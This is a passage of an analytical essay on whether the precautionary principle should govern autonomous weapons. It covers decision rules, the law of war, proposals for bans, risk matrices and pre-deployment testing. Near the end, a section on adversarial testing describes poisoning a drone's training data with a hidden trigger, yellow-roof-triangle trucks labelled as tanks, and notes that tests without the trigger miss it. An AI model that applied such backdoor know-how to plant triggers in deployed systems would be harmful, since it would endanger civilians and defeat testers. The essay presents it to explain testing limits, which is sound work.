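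The example arguably meets the first condition, because a range of 1% to 30% is very wide. It also meets the two conditions about outcomes, since 1,000 deaths is unacceptable and a failure with a probability of up to 30% is realistic. But the possible gain is 100 civilian lives, which a government can hardly claim to care little about. Gardiner's version therefore does not settle this case. It would apply more easily to a weapon whose only advantage over an existing one was a lower cost. One defence of the rule is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, but that is hard to maintain when the gain and the loss are both civilian lives.

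Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When they hold, several rules that normally conflict lead to the same decision, so these cases can't be used to work out which rule to follow when the rules disagree. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses safety practices in navigation to argue that ranking precautionary principles by strength makes little sense. The example gives this some support, because if the engineers established that the chance of failure was exactly 8%, the army would meet the strong version's burden of proof and could field the weapon, but maximin would still forbid it.

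Another candidate, minimax regret, defines regret as how much worse a choice turns out than the best alternative, and selects the choice with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose that fielding a weapon that fails would lead to 1,000 more deaths than holding it back, while holding back one that would have worked would lead to 100 more deaths than fielding it. Minimax regret then favours holding the weapon back, as maximin does. But if a reliable weapon would save 1,500 people instead of 100, holding it back has the larger possible regret, so minimax regret favours fielding it while maximin still favours holding it back. Some philosophers prefer minimax regret because it counts lost benefits, while others say that precaution simply means avoiding the worst outcome. The precautionary principle cannot consistently mean both rules, because they can favour different choices.

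Lara Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is ambiguity-aversion. Someone who can't put a sharp figure on the chance of failure should decide as if it were unfavourable, which in the example means using 30% and expecting to lose 230 lives. The other is risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. A simple way to do this is to start from the worst outcome and multiply the possible improvement of 1,100 lives by the square of $q$, the chance that the weapon is reliable:

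$-1000 + 1100q^2$

With a known 5% chance of failure, $q$ is 0.95 and the result is about −7, so a risk-avoidant government refuses a weapon that would spare 45 people on average. Risk-avoidance lowers the highest acceptable chance of failure from about 9% to just under 5%. Buchak considers risk-avoidance the better foundation for the precautionary principle. The choice of foundation affects how much testing can achieve. If the only problem is ambiguity, measuring the failure rate well enough removes the reason for extra caution, but a risk-avoidant government could accept the same measurement and still refuse the weapon.

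### Keeping the response in proportion

Steel's own solution is to make the response proportionate to how plausible and severe the threat is. He divides this requirement into two tests, consistency and efficiency.

Under the consistency test, the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. The rule "Reject any option that might lead to 100 avoidable deaths" fails this test if fielding the weapon might kill that many people and holding it back might leave 100 people to die whom it would have saved. The rule then excludes both options. Raising the threshold to 1,000 deaths excludes only fielding, if only fielding might lead to that many. Steel uses this test to answer the objection that the principle can recommend both for and against the same precaution. His closest example to a military decision is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version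 of the principle can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, nobody can use the principle to justify one.

Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the acceptable precautions. Suppose the army could confine the weapon to a stretch of sea with no civilian shipping, and this reduced the possible loss enough to meet the safety target. Efficiency would then favour that limit over refusing to deploy the weapon at all, if the limit cost less.

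A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the concern that his approach counts the same harm two or three times, because he wants precaution in the science as well as in the decision. Suppose the best estimate of the invented weapon's chance of failure is 4%, and that fielding it at that rate would spare 56 people on average. To be safe, the testers double the estimate to 8%. The approving official, also to be safe, halves the acceptable limit from 9% to 4.5%. The official then rejects the weapon, although neither of them wanted that much caution. They could avoid this if the testers reported their best estimate and its range, and the official added any margin once, openly.

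The same reviewer complains that Steel never clearly defines a catastrophe. The consistency test works in the example with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, but a government would still have to explain why it chose 1,000 and not 100.

### Precautions in attack are a different duty

The law of war imposes duties called precautions in attack, a name easily confused with the precautionary principle. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to minimise civilian harm, and must not launch a disproportionate attack. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

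These duties bind the people responsible for a particular attack, from planning until impact. The precautionary principle, if a government adopts it, also applies to others, such as the officials who decide years earlier whether to buy the weapon. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) reports that during the drafting of Article 57, some delegates said that particularly dangerous weapons should contain devices that make them harmless once they are out of the user's control. The article contains no such design rule.

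Emma Breeze (2023) explains in *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee* that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. She gives the example of a 2010 strike in the Afghan province of Takhar. American analysts were tracking a phone that they believed a Taliban leader was using under the alias Zabet Amanullah. The strike hit an election convoy carrying a man whose real name was Zabet Amanullah, and a local official said that ten people died. The international force insisted that it had hit the right man, but those who investigated the strike concluded that the analysts had mistaken two people for one. Checking Amanullah's identity was clearly a feasible precaution, because he was so well known that a simple internet search could have confirmed who he was.

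Article 57 does not, however, require the commander to have better information when it is out of reach. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the law of war requires reasonable, good-faith judgements based on the information people have or should have, not certainty. Under the strong precautionary principle, by contrast, missing information counts against whoever wants to act. The law of war comes closest to this in its rules on doubt. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are, and a similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools.

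Trumbull's own example illustrates the difference between precautions in attack and the precautionary principle. He imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one in ten school buses for armoured vehicles. A commander who knows this can take the sensible precaution of launching it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. If the tests had included no buses, the commander would have had no particular reason to wait for darkness. The precautionary principle concerns whether anyone should field the drone before testers have filled that gap in the tests.

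Some writers nevertheless call Article 57 "the precautionary principle". Breeze does so throughout the evidence to the British Parliament, and says that any autonomous weapon would have to meet it. Breeze also holds that developing and fielding such weapons is not itself a problem under the law of war, provided that states carry out legal reviews of them. A reader who knows the term from environmental law could wrongly conclude that Breeze thinks the manufacturer must prove the weapon safe before anyone fields it. The confusion can also help governments, because a defence ministry could truthfully say that its commanders follow "the precautionary principle" in every attack without having decided what to do about a weapon whose failure rate nobody knows.

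### Does the principle bind states in matters of weapons?

No general rule of international law obliges states to apply the precautionary principle when they acquire weapons. The Rio Declaration is not a treaty, and its Principle 15 concerns the environment. The declaration's Principle 24, on warfare, requires states only to respect the law that protects the environment in armed conflict and to help develop it. The treaties on climate change and biodiversity contain wording similar to Principle 15, but they do not deal with weapons. The European Commission asserted in 2000 that the precautionary principle had become a general principle of international law, but the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had declined to decide that question in 1998.

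The precautionary principle appears in the law of war as a protection for the environment. Under Rule 44 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, a lack of scientific certainty about an operation's environmental effects does not excuse a party to the conflict from taking precautions. The study has no equivalent rule about a weapon's uncertain effects on civilians.

Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016) make a more ambitious argument in *Autonomy and uncertainty*. They look to international environmental law for principles that could deal with the unpredictability of autonomous weapons, and argue that states could already consider these principles when they review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Article 36 allows this because it requires a state to check a weapon against the Protocol and any other rule of international law that applies to that state. But this would not oblige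 states to apply the principles. A reviewer would still need to find a rule that prohibits the weapon's use, and Principle 15 does not prohibit any weapon.

The more lasting part of Bhuta and Pantazopoulos's argument is their criticism of how lawyers discuss these weapons. They observe that if everyone defines an autonomous weapon as a machine that can follow the law of war, a lawyer can only answer, "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true, then …". Lawyers then neglect the earlier question of what standards the law sets for designing, testing and authorising the weapon.

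Due diligence, the standard of care that many international rules require of states, is part of the answer. Coco and Dias apply several of these rules to military AI, including one from the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. "Knowingly" includes what the state should have known. Coco and Dias argue that a state can't plead ignorance when an AI system causes harm in conditions it was not trained for, because engineers have documented this kind of failure so well.

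The no-harm principle comes closer to precaution. It requires states to prevent significant harm to people, property or the environment across their borders, and it applies even when the harm is only a risk, including when disastrous harm is unlikely. It would cover the hypothetical weapon even if the chance of failure were only 1%. Some lawyers doubt that the principle extends beyond the environment, but Coco and Dias reply that it dates back to disputes over matters such as weapons and hostile propaganda, long before the environment was a global concern. Still, the principle fits a drone that strays from a test range into a neighbouring country better than one that a state launches at an enemy, because in an attack the state intends to cause harm and the law of war governs how it may do so.

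States also have a duty to ensure respect for the law of war, which applies in peacetime and covers developing and selling weapons. Coco and Dias argue that a foreseeable violation is enough to trigger this duty. They similarly argue that under human rights law, a state can't use AI's unpredictability as an excuse for inaction. That is very close to the weak precautionary principle, and it rests on binding law.

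But a burden of proof applies before a state fields a weapon, whereas a state breaches the Corfu Channel rule or the duty to ensure respect only once harm has happened. To breach the no-harm principle, it must also have failed to compensate the victim. Due diligence also requires only what a state can reasonably do. Coco and Dias want states to take the utmost care with lethal autonomous weapons, even where the chance of error is slight. A government that had tested the hypothetical weapon as carefully as it could, and still knew only that the chance of failure lay between 1% and 30%, might meet that standard and field it, but under the Wingspread Statement's burden of proof it would have to keep the weapon in storage.

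## Does the principle call for a ban, for limits or for neither?

A government can decide alone to keep a doubtful weapon in storage, but a rule about autonomous weapons in general needs many states to agree. Campaigners have asked for a treaty that bans the weapons before they do harm. The ICRC would ban those whose effects nobody can predict well enough and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Some would match the rules to the level of risk, and others would rely on the existing law of war. Only the campaigners appeal to the precautionary principle by name, although parts of the other arguments follow similar reasoning.

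### A ban before anyone has shown harm

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, began calling for a pre-emptive ban in April 2013. That November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) made the case for a ban to diplomats at the CCW in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013).

The memorandum applies the Rio Declaration's wording to autonomous weapons. It argues that the weapons threaten serious and irreversible damage, because armies that have the technology are unlikely to give it up. Scientific certainty is lacking, because nobody has proved or disproved that engineers can make the weapons comply with the law of war. A treaty would be cost-effective, because negotiating one would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent. The memorandum concludes that states should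 act now and that whoever wants the weapons must prove them harmless.

The argument so far supports some action, but not necessarily a total ban. The memorandum's case for a ban depends on three further premises. First, an army that owns a weapon for limited purposes may be tempted to use it for others in the heat of battle. Second, a total ban is simpler to enforce than conditions on use, because nobody has to work out whether a particular attack met them. Third, engineers will improve the weapons by trial and error, and civilians may die from the errors.

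That last premise applies well to learned behaviour, since engineers retrain a network on footage of its failures, including ones they never foresaw. But they can also collect such footage on a test range. The premise is therefore a good reason not to test these weapons in combat, but a weaker reason to forbid all development.

The memorandum also calls the precautionary principle a general principle of international law, though that status remains disputed. The memorandum's cost calculation covers negotiating, monitoring and enforcing a treaty, but leaves out any civilians a more accurate weapon might have spared.

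Human Rights Watch has since moved towards a mixture of bans and rules. Its *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposed a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force and ban weapons that operate without it. By 2025, Common Dreams was reporting a call to "prohibit and regulate". Some campaign material does not use the precautionary principle. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* treats dangerous unpredictability as an established fact and attributes it to programmers who want to stay ahead of enemy systems. That explanation does not fit image classifiers, which are not trained to be unpredictable. An argument from known danger does not need the principle, but it does need evidence of the danger.

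### A ban on weapons that nobody can predict well enough

The ICRC (2021) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Existing law already prohibits weapons that an army can't direct at a specific military objective or whose effects it can't limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that people can't direct a weapon or limit its effects in this way if they can't reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike, and that a legal reviewer can't approve a weapon whose workings are opaque. It concludes that such weapons are already unlawful and that a treaty should expressly prohibit them.

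This argument comes from the law of war, but it treats missing knowledge the same way the strong precautionary principle does. It is enough that the weapon's user can't tell whether it would hit civilians, even if nobody has shown that it would.

The ICRC acknowledges that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, because the user never knows exactly what they will strike, or when and where. A ban on every unpredictable weapon would therefore cover all autonomous weapons. Machine learning adds to the problem because people struggle to understand how the weapon works even before it is used in a complicated environment. The ICRC proposes banning only autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently" understood, predicted and explained. It also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on the targets and use of all other autonomous weapons.

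### Temporary bans, or the law as it stands

In *Beyond Deadlock* (2022), the philosopher Maciej Zając proposes moratoria, renewable every few years, instead of permanent bans on weapons that learn in combat, very small weapons and weapons that target people. Nobody can know yet whether engineers will solve the hardest problems of obeying the law of war, and a permanent ban might forfeit the benefits if they do. But Zając would allow none of these weapons until someone has demonstrated compliance. This places the burden of proof where the Wingspread Statement does, though Zając doesn't mention the precautionary principle. The renewal date serves the same purpose as the European Commission's requirement to review precautions as new data come in.

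Defenders of existing law reply that distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack apply to every weapon. If a weapon can't comply with these rules, it is already illegal, and if it can, a new treaty would forbid something lawful. Russia took this position in 2019, saying that states could deal with the concerns "through faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms" (quoted in Sauer, 2021, *Stepping back from the brink*). *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), an article in an Indian defence journal, finds too little cause to ban a weapon that no army has used in combat. That reasoning conflicts with the precautionary principle, because the lack of a combat record is part of the uncertainty.

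Human Rights Watch and IHRC answer that the law of war mostly governs how armies use weapons, but a treaty could also forbid making them. The ICRC and Russia agree that existing law binds autonomous weapons, but the ICRC doubts that armies will all draw the same limits from it unless a treaty spells them out.

These positions would treat a weapon differently if its chance of failure were known only to lie between 1% and 30%. The campaigners' original ban would forbid it, even if tests later showed that the chance was only 1%. The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons would forbid it only if so wide a range made it count as unpredictable, and better tests could then lift the ban on it. Under existing law alone, an army could field it unless a reviewer found it unlawful.

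### The ban on blinding lasers

On 13 October 1995, states added a protocol to the CCW that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Campaigners and the ICRC both cite it as a success. The ICRC counts it and an 1868 declaration against exploding bullets among the most effective steps in humanitarian disarmament, because both came before the weapons were in wide use.

*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by an ICRC lawyer who took part in the work, describes how a Swedish and Swiss proposal on blinding lasers failed in 1986 because a few states wanted the weapons and most of the others thought they were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied whether armies were likely to get the weapons and what a laser does to the eye. They also compared blindness with other battle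 injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead.

Two products ended much of the indifference to blinding laser weapons. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. An American laser mounted on an M16 rifle, which could blind at up to a kilometre, was also close to production.

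The United States at first opposed a protocol, and its military lawyers had concluded that deliberate blinding was legal, according to Human Rights Watch. The group published a report on the American programmes in May 1995, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. The Pentagon changed its policy on 1 September, three weeks before the conference. Relying on existing law would have left the decision to lawyers who had already concluded that the practice was legal.

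By 1995, experts knew how a laser destroys the retina, that the damage is permanent and that soldiers had no effective protection. It had been uncertain whether anyone would sell the weapons in quantity, but the arms fair largely removed that doubt. The ban therefore prevented a harm that people understood well, so it is a poor example of acting on the precautionary principle, which is for harms that people do not yet understand. With a trained drone, states would have to decide without knowing how often it will attack the wrong object.

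The ban on blinding laser weapons may not have come before the first casualty. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier who was looking through a rangefinder during the 1991 Gulf War. The ICRC regarded him as one of the weapon's first known victims. Even so, the ban came well before any army used such lasers on a large scale.

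The ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because it restricted little. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and the ban does not cover accidental blinding by these lasers. Ten states wanted to outlaw production as well, but four objected that this would require inspections, and the delegates dropped the proposal. The law professor Rebecca Crootof adds that armies could often get the same result from dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily. The protocol still lets armies use a laser to kill, which Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls "morally bizarre".

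Crootof combines two historical studies into a list of twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. They include a weapon that isn't very effective, an alternative that does the same job, a narrow and clear prohibition, detectable violations, and a public campaign. Blinding lasers have many of these features. Crootof judges that autonomous weapons have only the campaign and are more like the crossbow and the submarine, which past attempts at prohibition failed to stop.

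Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, the memorandum Crootof was answering, admits that a blinding laser is one type of weapon while autonomous weapons are a broad class that could transform war. It concludes that these differences make a ban more urgent. Crootof objects that they are why states will refuse one. Both claims can be true, because a weapon that would transform war may be more dangerous to allow and harder to give up. The blinding laser ban shows that states can ban a weapon early when few of them badly want it.

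Learned behaviour makes autonomous weapons even less like blinding lasers. An inspector can measure a laser's power and wavelength to judge whether it could blind someone, but Sauer notes that nobody can tell from the outside how far a drone depends on its operator. The ICRC warns that a software upgrade, or merely a change of doctrine, could make many remote-controlled weapons autonomous.

A critic in Just Security argues that the ban on blinding lasers may become outdated, because doctors are learning to treat blindness that once seemed permanent. A rule that names a technology can remain in force after the facts that justified it have changed. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would be less prone to this problem, because it would stop applying to a weapon once engineers had made its effects predictable enough.

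### One drone in a risk matrix

A government could assess the risk of each weapon and set the rules accordingly, instead of choosing between a ban and existing law for a whole class of weapons. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, adapts a risk assessment method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for this purpose.

A hypothetical drone searches ten kilometres of road for tanks. Its network is frozen, and the engineers trained and tested it on pictures from their own country. The assessment starts with the hazard, meaning the features of the weapon that could cause harm. These include wrong labels, the size of the warhead and the length of road the drone covers. Exposure means the people and things within its reach, such as farm traffic, a daily bus and the army's own trucks. Vulnerability covers what makes harm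 to them more likely or worse. The bus passengers don't know a drone is overhead, and the nearest hospital is two hours away. Response covers measures that reduce the risk, such as a boundary the drone can't cross, a time limit and a radio link for cancelling the attack.

These factors also affect one another. Jamming might cut the radio link at the same time as smoke makes the pictures harder to classify, so the operator cannot intervene when the network most needs checking. Outside pressures, such as a political crisis, may also lead a government to send the drone into action before anyone has finished testing it.

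The assessor then gives the possible harm a severity and a likelihood, and reads a rating from a matrix. Blanchard and colleagues offer this one as an illustration:

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | low | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Serious | negligible | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Moderate | negligible | low | high | high | high |
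| Light | negligible | negligible | low | high | high |
| Minimal | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible |

Suppose the testers estimate a 5% chance per flight that the drone will hit the bus. Under the matrix, the risk is low if killing a busload of people counts as "major", but negligible if it counts only as "serious". Somebody has to decide whether thirty deaths are major or serious, because no instrument can measure that.

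The rating also depends on what the 5% refers to. If the army plans 20 flights and each carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one strike on the bus is

$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$

A 64% likelihood of major harm is rated extreme. The drone, the road and the error rate have not changed, and the matrix does not settle whether the assessor should consider one flight or the whole campaign. The campaign is the more sensible choice for a weapon that an army will use repeatedly, because a ministry approves the drone for all its flights.

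The next step is to assess the quality of the evidence. The testers have no pictures from the country where the drone will fly, and trained detectors often do much worse in unfamiliar places. Blanchard and colleagues would let weak knowledge raise the rating, so a likelihood below 20% with little evidence could be treated like one of 20–40% with solid support. The drone's rating for a single flight would then rise from low to high. This is the most precautionary part of the method, because a lack of knowledge raises the weapon's rating. But someone still has to judge how weak the knowledge is, and testers who have already raised their estimate to be safe would count the same doubt twice.

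The last step asks how much risk the community will tolerate. Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which compares a protected principle with the interest that conflicts with it:

$\text{result} = \dfrac{I \times W_x}{C \times W_y}$

Here $I$ is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and $C$ is how important the military purpose is in this case. $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the general weights of the principle and the purpose. A higher result favours protecting the principle. With equal weights, an interference of 4 and an importance of 2 give a result of 2. If the ministry says that the war depends on this road and raises the importance to 16, the result drops to 0.25, although the drone has not changed.

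Blanchard and colleagues decline to supply actual numbers because people could see them as arbitrary. They want a forum of states, armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to set the thresholds, but admit that it is hard to say who belongs to a global community that would do this. Under their framework, these thresholds determine whether each weapon is prohibited, approved under conditions or generally approved. The framework's main benefit is that people who disagree can see whether they differ over the error rate or over how much a bus full of passengers matters.

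### Holding a weapon back can also cost lives

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Laws of Fear* (2005) argues that the strong version of the principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker proves it safe protects some patients from side effects, but others may die of the disease in the meantime. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

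For weapons, the objection is that a trained drone might kill fewer civilians than whatever the army would otherwise use. Defenders of such weapons, whose hopes Sauer summarises, say that machines don't panic or take revenge, and can wait before returning fire because they need not protect themselves. They add that machines may one day distinguish civilians from soldiers better than people do. If so, a ban would also lead to civilian deaths. The defenders could even reverse the burden of proof and ask the ministry to show that leaving the drone in storage is safe.

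Human Rights Watch and IHRC reply that a machine without fear also lacks the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians, even when their commanders order them to. This is a serious point about massacres, but it doesn't show which weapon would kill more civilians in an ordinary attack on a tank.

The ICRC says the proper comparison is between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who launch weapons at targets they have not specifically chosen. It considers comparing machines with humans a mistake, because a human uses the weapon in both cases. The ICRC's framing is better, but it also concludes that autonomy makes attacks less precise. This is plausible if we compare the same drone with and without a pilot choosing the target. It may be false if we compare a drone with an artillery barrage, since gunners choose their target and some of the shells still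 land on the houses next to it.

A stronger reply is that armies can keep much of the accuracy without the autonomy. The same network can draw a box around a tank on the pilot's screen and let the pilot decide whether to attack. A ban on autonomous attack would then mainly take away the army's ability to strike without a radio link, react at machine speed and control many drones with few people. These are military advantages, and they spare civilians only in some circumstances, such as when jamming prevents remote piloting and the army would otherwise fire artillery.

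Steel's consistency test rules out any version of the principle that also forbids the precaution it recommends, which offers a way out of the paralysis. Applying the principle still requires estimates of the harm from deploying the weapons and the harm from restricting them. The evidence for these estimates is uneven, because researchers have measured how much accuracy detectors lose in unfamiliar places, while many of the humanitarian gains are predictions about future weapons. The measurements also compare a detector's accuracy only between places, so they don't show whether it is more or less accurate than a gun crew.

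Sunstein's objection therefore applies most strongly to a permanent ban, which would remain in force even if later tests showed that a weapon spared civilians. It applies less to a moratorium, but delay can also lead to deaths. If a drone would have spared 50 civilians a year, waiting two years for the tests would result in 100 more civilian deaths. The wait is worth it only if it is likely enough that the tests would reveal a greater harm.

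### Would rivals hold back too?

A government may accept the arguments for caution and still fear that its enemy won't. Autonomous drones don't need a radio link that the enemy can jam, they react faster than remote-controlled ones, and one operator can manage dozens or hundreds of them. Sauer explains that blinding lasers were a niche capability that armies could give up without losing much, whereas armies expect autonomy to change the way they fight. The United States, China and Russia are pursuing it, and India sees a chance to catch up.

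Human Rights Watch and IHRC answer that the arms race is itself a reason to ban the weapons early, because each country that acquires them encourages others to follow. They expect the stigma of a ban to restrain even governments outside the treaty, and cite Syria, which agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013 after international criticism. But UN-backed investigators later found that the Syrian government used sarin again in April 2017, which weakens the example. Stigma may make a weapon rarer, but an army that expects to face that weapon will still want a defence.

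Sauer thinks restraint is in the great powers' own interest. Autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy for almost nothing or steal, so no country is likely to keep its lead for long. Experts made a similar case against blinding lasers in 1991, when they expected the rich countries' advantage to last 20 or 30 years at most.

The dispute is about what each rival wants most. Both will build the weapons if each most wants to be the only one with them and least wants to be the only one without them. If each most wants neither side to have them, both can hold back, but only while each trusts the other to do the same. Sauer tries to convince governments that they are in the second situation. Trust would still be difficult, because either side could break the agreement with hidden software.

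Zając suggests starting with a regional ban, where trust is easier. Thirteen of the about forty countries that have endorsed a ban are in Latin America, and neighbours there could agree on one for their region. A similar treaty on nuclear weapons has been in force among African states since 2009. A regional ban would not protect its members from attack by an outside power, but it could prevent an arms race between neighbours.

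Military rivalry is a much better argument against a general ban than against the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons. An army has its own reasons to avoid a drone that may attack its own trucks or waste its warhead on a bus. Blanchard and colleagues think that no military would, or should, deploy a completely unpredictable weapon. The temptation is to use weapons that fail occasionally, mostly harming the other side's civilians. An army losing a war may well think such a drone worth using, but a rule that applied only when armies found it convenient would not protect those civilians.

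### Where does "unpredictable" begin?

When the ICRC announced its position, Paul Scharre of CNAS told Defense One (2021) to expect a debate about what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". Blanchard and colleagues explain that the term is open to debate because predictability is a matter of degree. Real weapons fall between the two extremes, so no natural boundary separates those that a ban should cover from the rest. They add that a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm.

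The wording also leaves open how fully people must be able to explain a weapon's functioning. The ICRC's 2021 proposal concerned weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, while its 2026 paper refers to their "functioning and effects". A small drone's battery and warhead limit its effects, and good tests might show how often it picks the wrong vehicle, but nobody may be able to explain how its neural network tells a tank from a truck. If the ban strictly required people to explain how a weapon functions, it could cover nearly every weapon that uses a neural network to select targets. If people only had to anticipate what will trigger a strike, many of these weapons might pass.

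Lawmakers often have to set a threshold for something that varies by degree. Delegates did so in 1995, when they had to define blindness, although a laser often destroys only part of a person's sight. They settled on a visual acuity below 20/200, which means seeing less at 20 feet than a person with normal sight can see at 200. Doswald-Beck reports that eye specialists thought acuity was the wrong measure, because it was designed around blurred vision from diseases such as cataracts, while a laser burns away parts of the retina. The delegates kept the figure because acuity was the only internationally recognised scale they had, and they added a written description of the disability.

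The lack of a natural boundary between predictable and unpredictable weapons doesn't defeat a ban on the unpredictable ones. The harder problem is that predictability has no standard test like the eye chart for eyesight. One possible measure is the range of failure rates consistent with the test results. Suppose that tests place one drone's failure rate between 4% and 6% and another's between 1% and 30%. The second drone may actually fail less often, but it is less predictable. A rule that the top of the range must be below 10% would allow the first drone and exclude the second.

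An army could satisfy such a rule by testing its drone only on empty roads in good weather. The resulting figure would be precise, but it would be of little use for predicting how the drone would perform on a road with buses.

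## How much can testing before deployment prove?

Testers have four main ways to find out how a drone will behave on a road with buses. They can show the drone's neural network pictures it has not seen, fly the drone in a simulator, fly it on a test range, and ask people to try to fool it. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), no single method can produce enough evidence.

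### Pictures the network has not seen

A network can do well on its training pictures by memorising them, so testers hold some pictures back. Colijn and Podar describe the common practice of splitting one collection of data at random into training and testing parts. This catches memorising but reveals little about distribution shift, because both parts come from the same places and cameras. The landmine detector that did best in Italy and poorly in the United States would have passed such a test.

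Held-back pictures also lose their value if engineers use them repeatedly. Suppose engineers train 20 versions of a network, each of which would mislabel 5% of vehicles in the long run, and test them all on the same 1,000 held-back pictures. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically show an error rate of about 3.7% through luck alone. Engineers who pick that version and honestly report its score will understate its long-run error rate by about a quarter.

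The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires an independent set of test data that is kept secret from the developers and shares no items with their own sets. The test data must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the place where the system will operate, but the value of that measurement depends on how well the military predicts where it will fight.

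### Simulators and test ranges

Simulated flights are inexpensive. The Department of Defense guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and could cover trillions of scenarios. Testers can simulate a school bus driving past a burning tank without endangering anyone. They can also repeat a flight with fog as the only change, which is impossible in outdoor tests.

Engineers can investigate a failure in the simulator, but a success is weaker evidence because simulated smoke may lack the features of real smoke that cause the network to make errors. Testers can fly the same route in the simulator and on a range and compare the results, but only in conditions available at the range.

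Range trials test the whole weapon, including how it performs when its camera vibrates and its radio is jammed. They can also expose faults introduced after training. Engineers often have to compress a network to fit a drone's small processor, for instance by rounding its parameters, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider how this affects the network's behaviour. The manual also says testers should find out how well operators can predict the system's actions and whether they notice when it does something unexpected.

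Test flights on a range are slow and expensive, and they take place on the army's own terrain, usually among its own vehicles. Testers will not endanger civilians, so these flights don't test how an armed drone responds to a bus full of passengers.

### People who try to fool it

Under the Department of Defense manual, survivability tests must include evasion (deceiving the system while it is in use) and data poisoning (tampering with its training data).

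An enemy can defeat all the other tests by poisoning the training data. Suppose the enemy adds several hundred pictures of trucks that have a small yellow triangle on the roof and are labelled "tank". The network may learn to label ordinary trucks correctly but trucks with triangles as tanks. Tests that contain no triangles will not reveal the error. Testers who can inspect the training data have some chance of spotting the altered pictures, but those who only see the finished network would have to guess what triggers the error.

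A red team that fools the weapon proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt does not prove that the weapon is robust, because the team may have lacked time or imagination. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match the real threat. The team's results also cannot be converted into a failure rate for the war. Because the team looks for the worst cases, success in 8 of 10 attempts does not show that the drone will fail 80% of the time.

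### The rule of three

Suppose the drone completes $n$ trials without a single failure. Its true failure rate, $p$, may still be above zero, because a drone that fails once in 1,000 flights will usually get through 100 without trouble. If the trials are independent, the chance of a flawless record is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of $p$ that would have given this record less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

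$(1-p)^n = 0.05$

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$p \approx 3/n$

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. That means a drone with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20. The chance that a drone that passes really has a failure rate below 1% also depends on how reliable such drones usually are, so it may not be 95%.

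| Failure rate to rule out | Flawless trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | just over 4 years |

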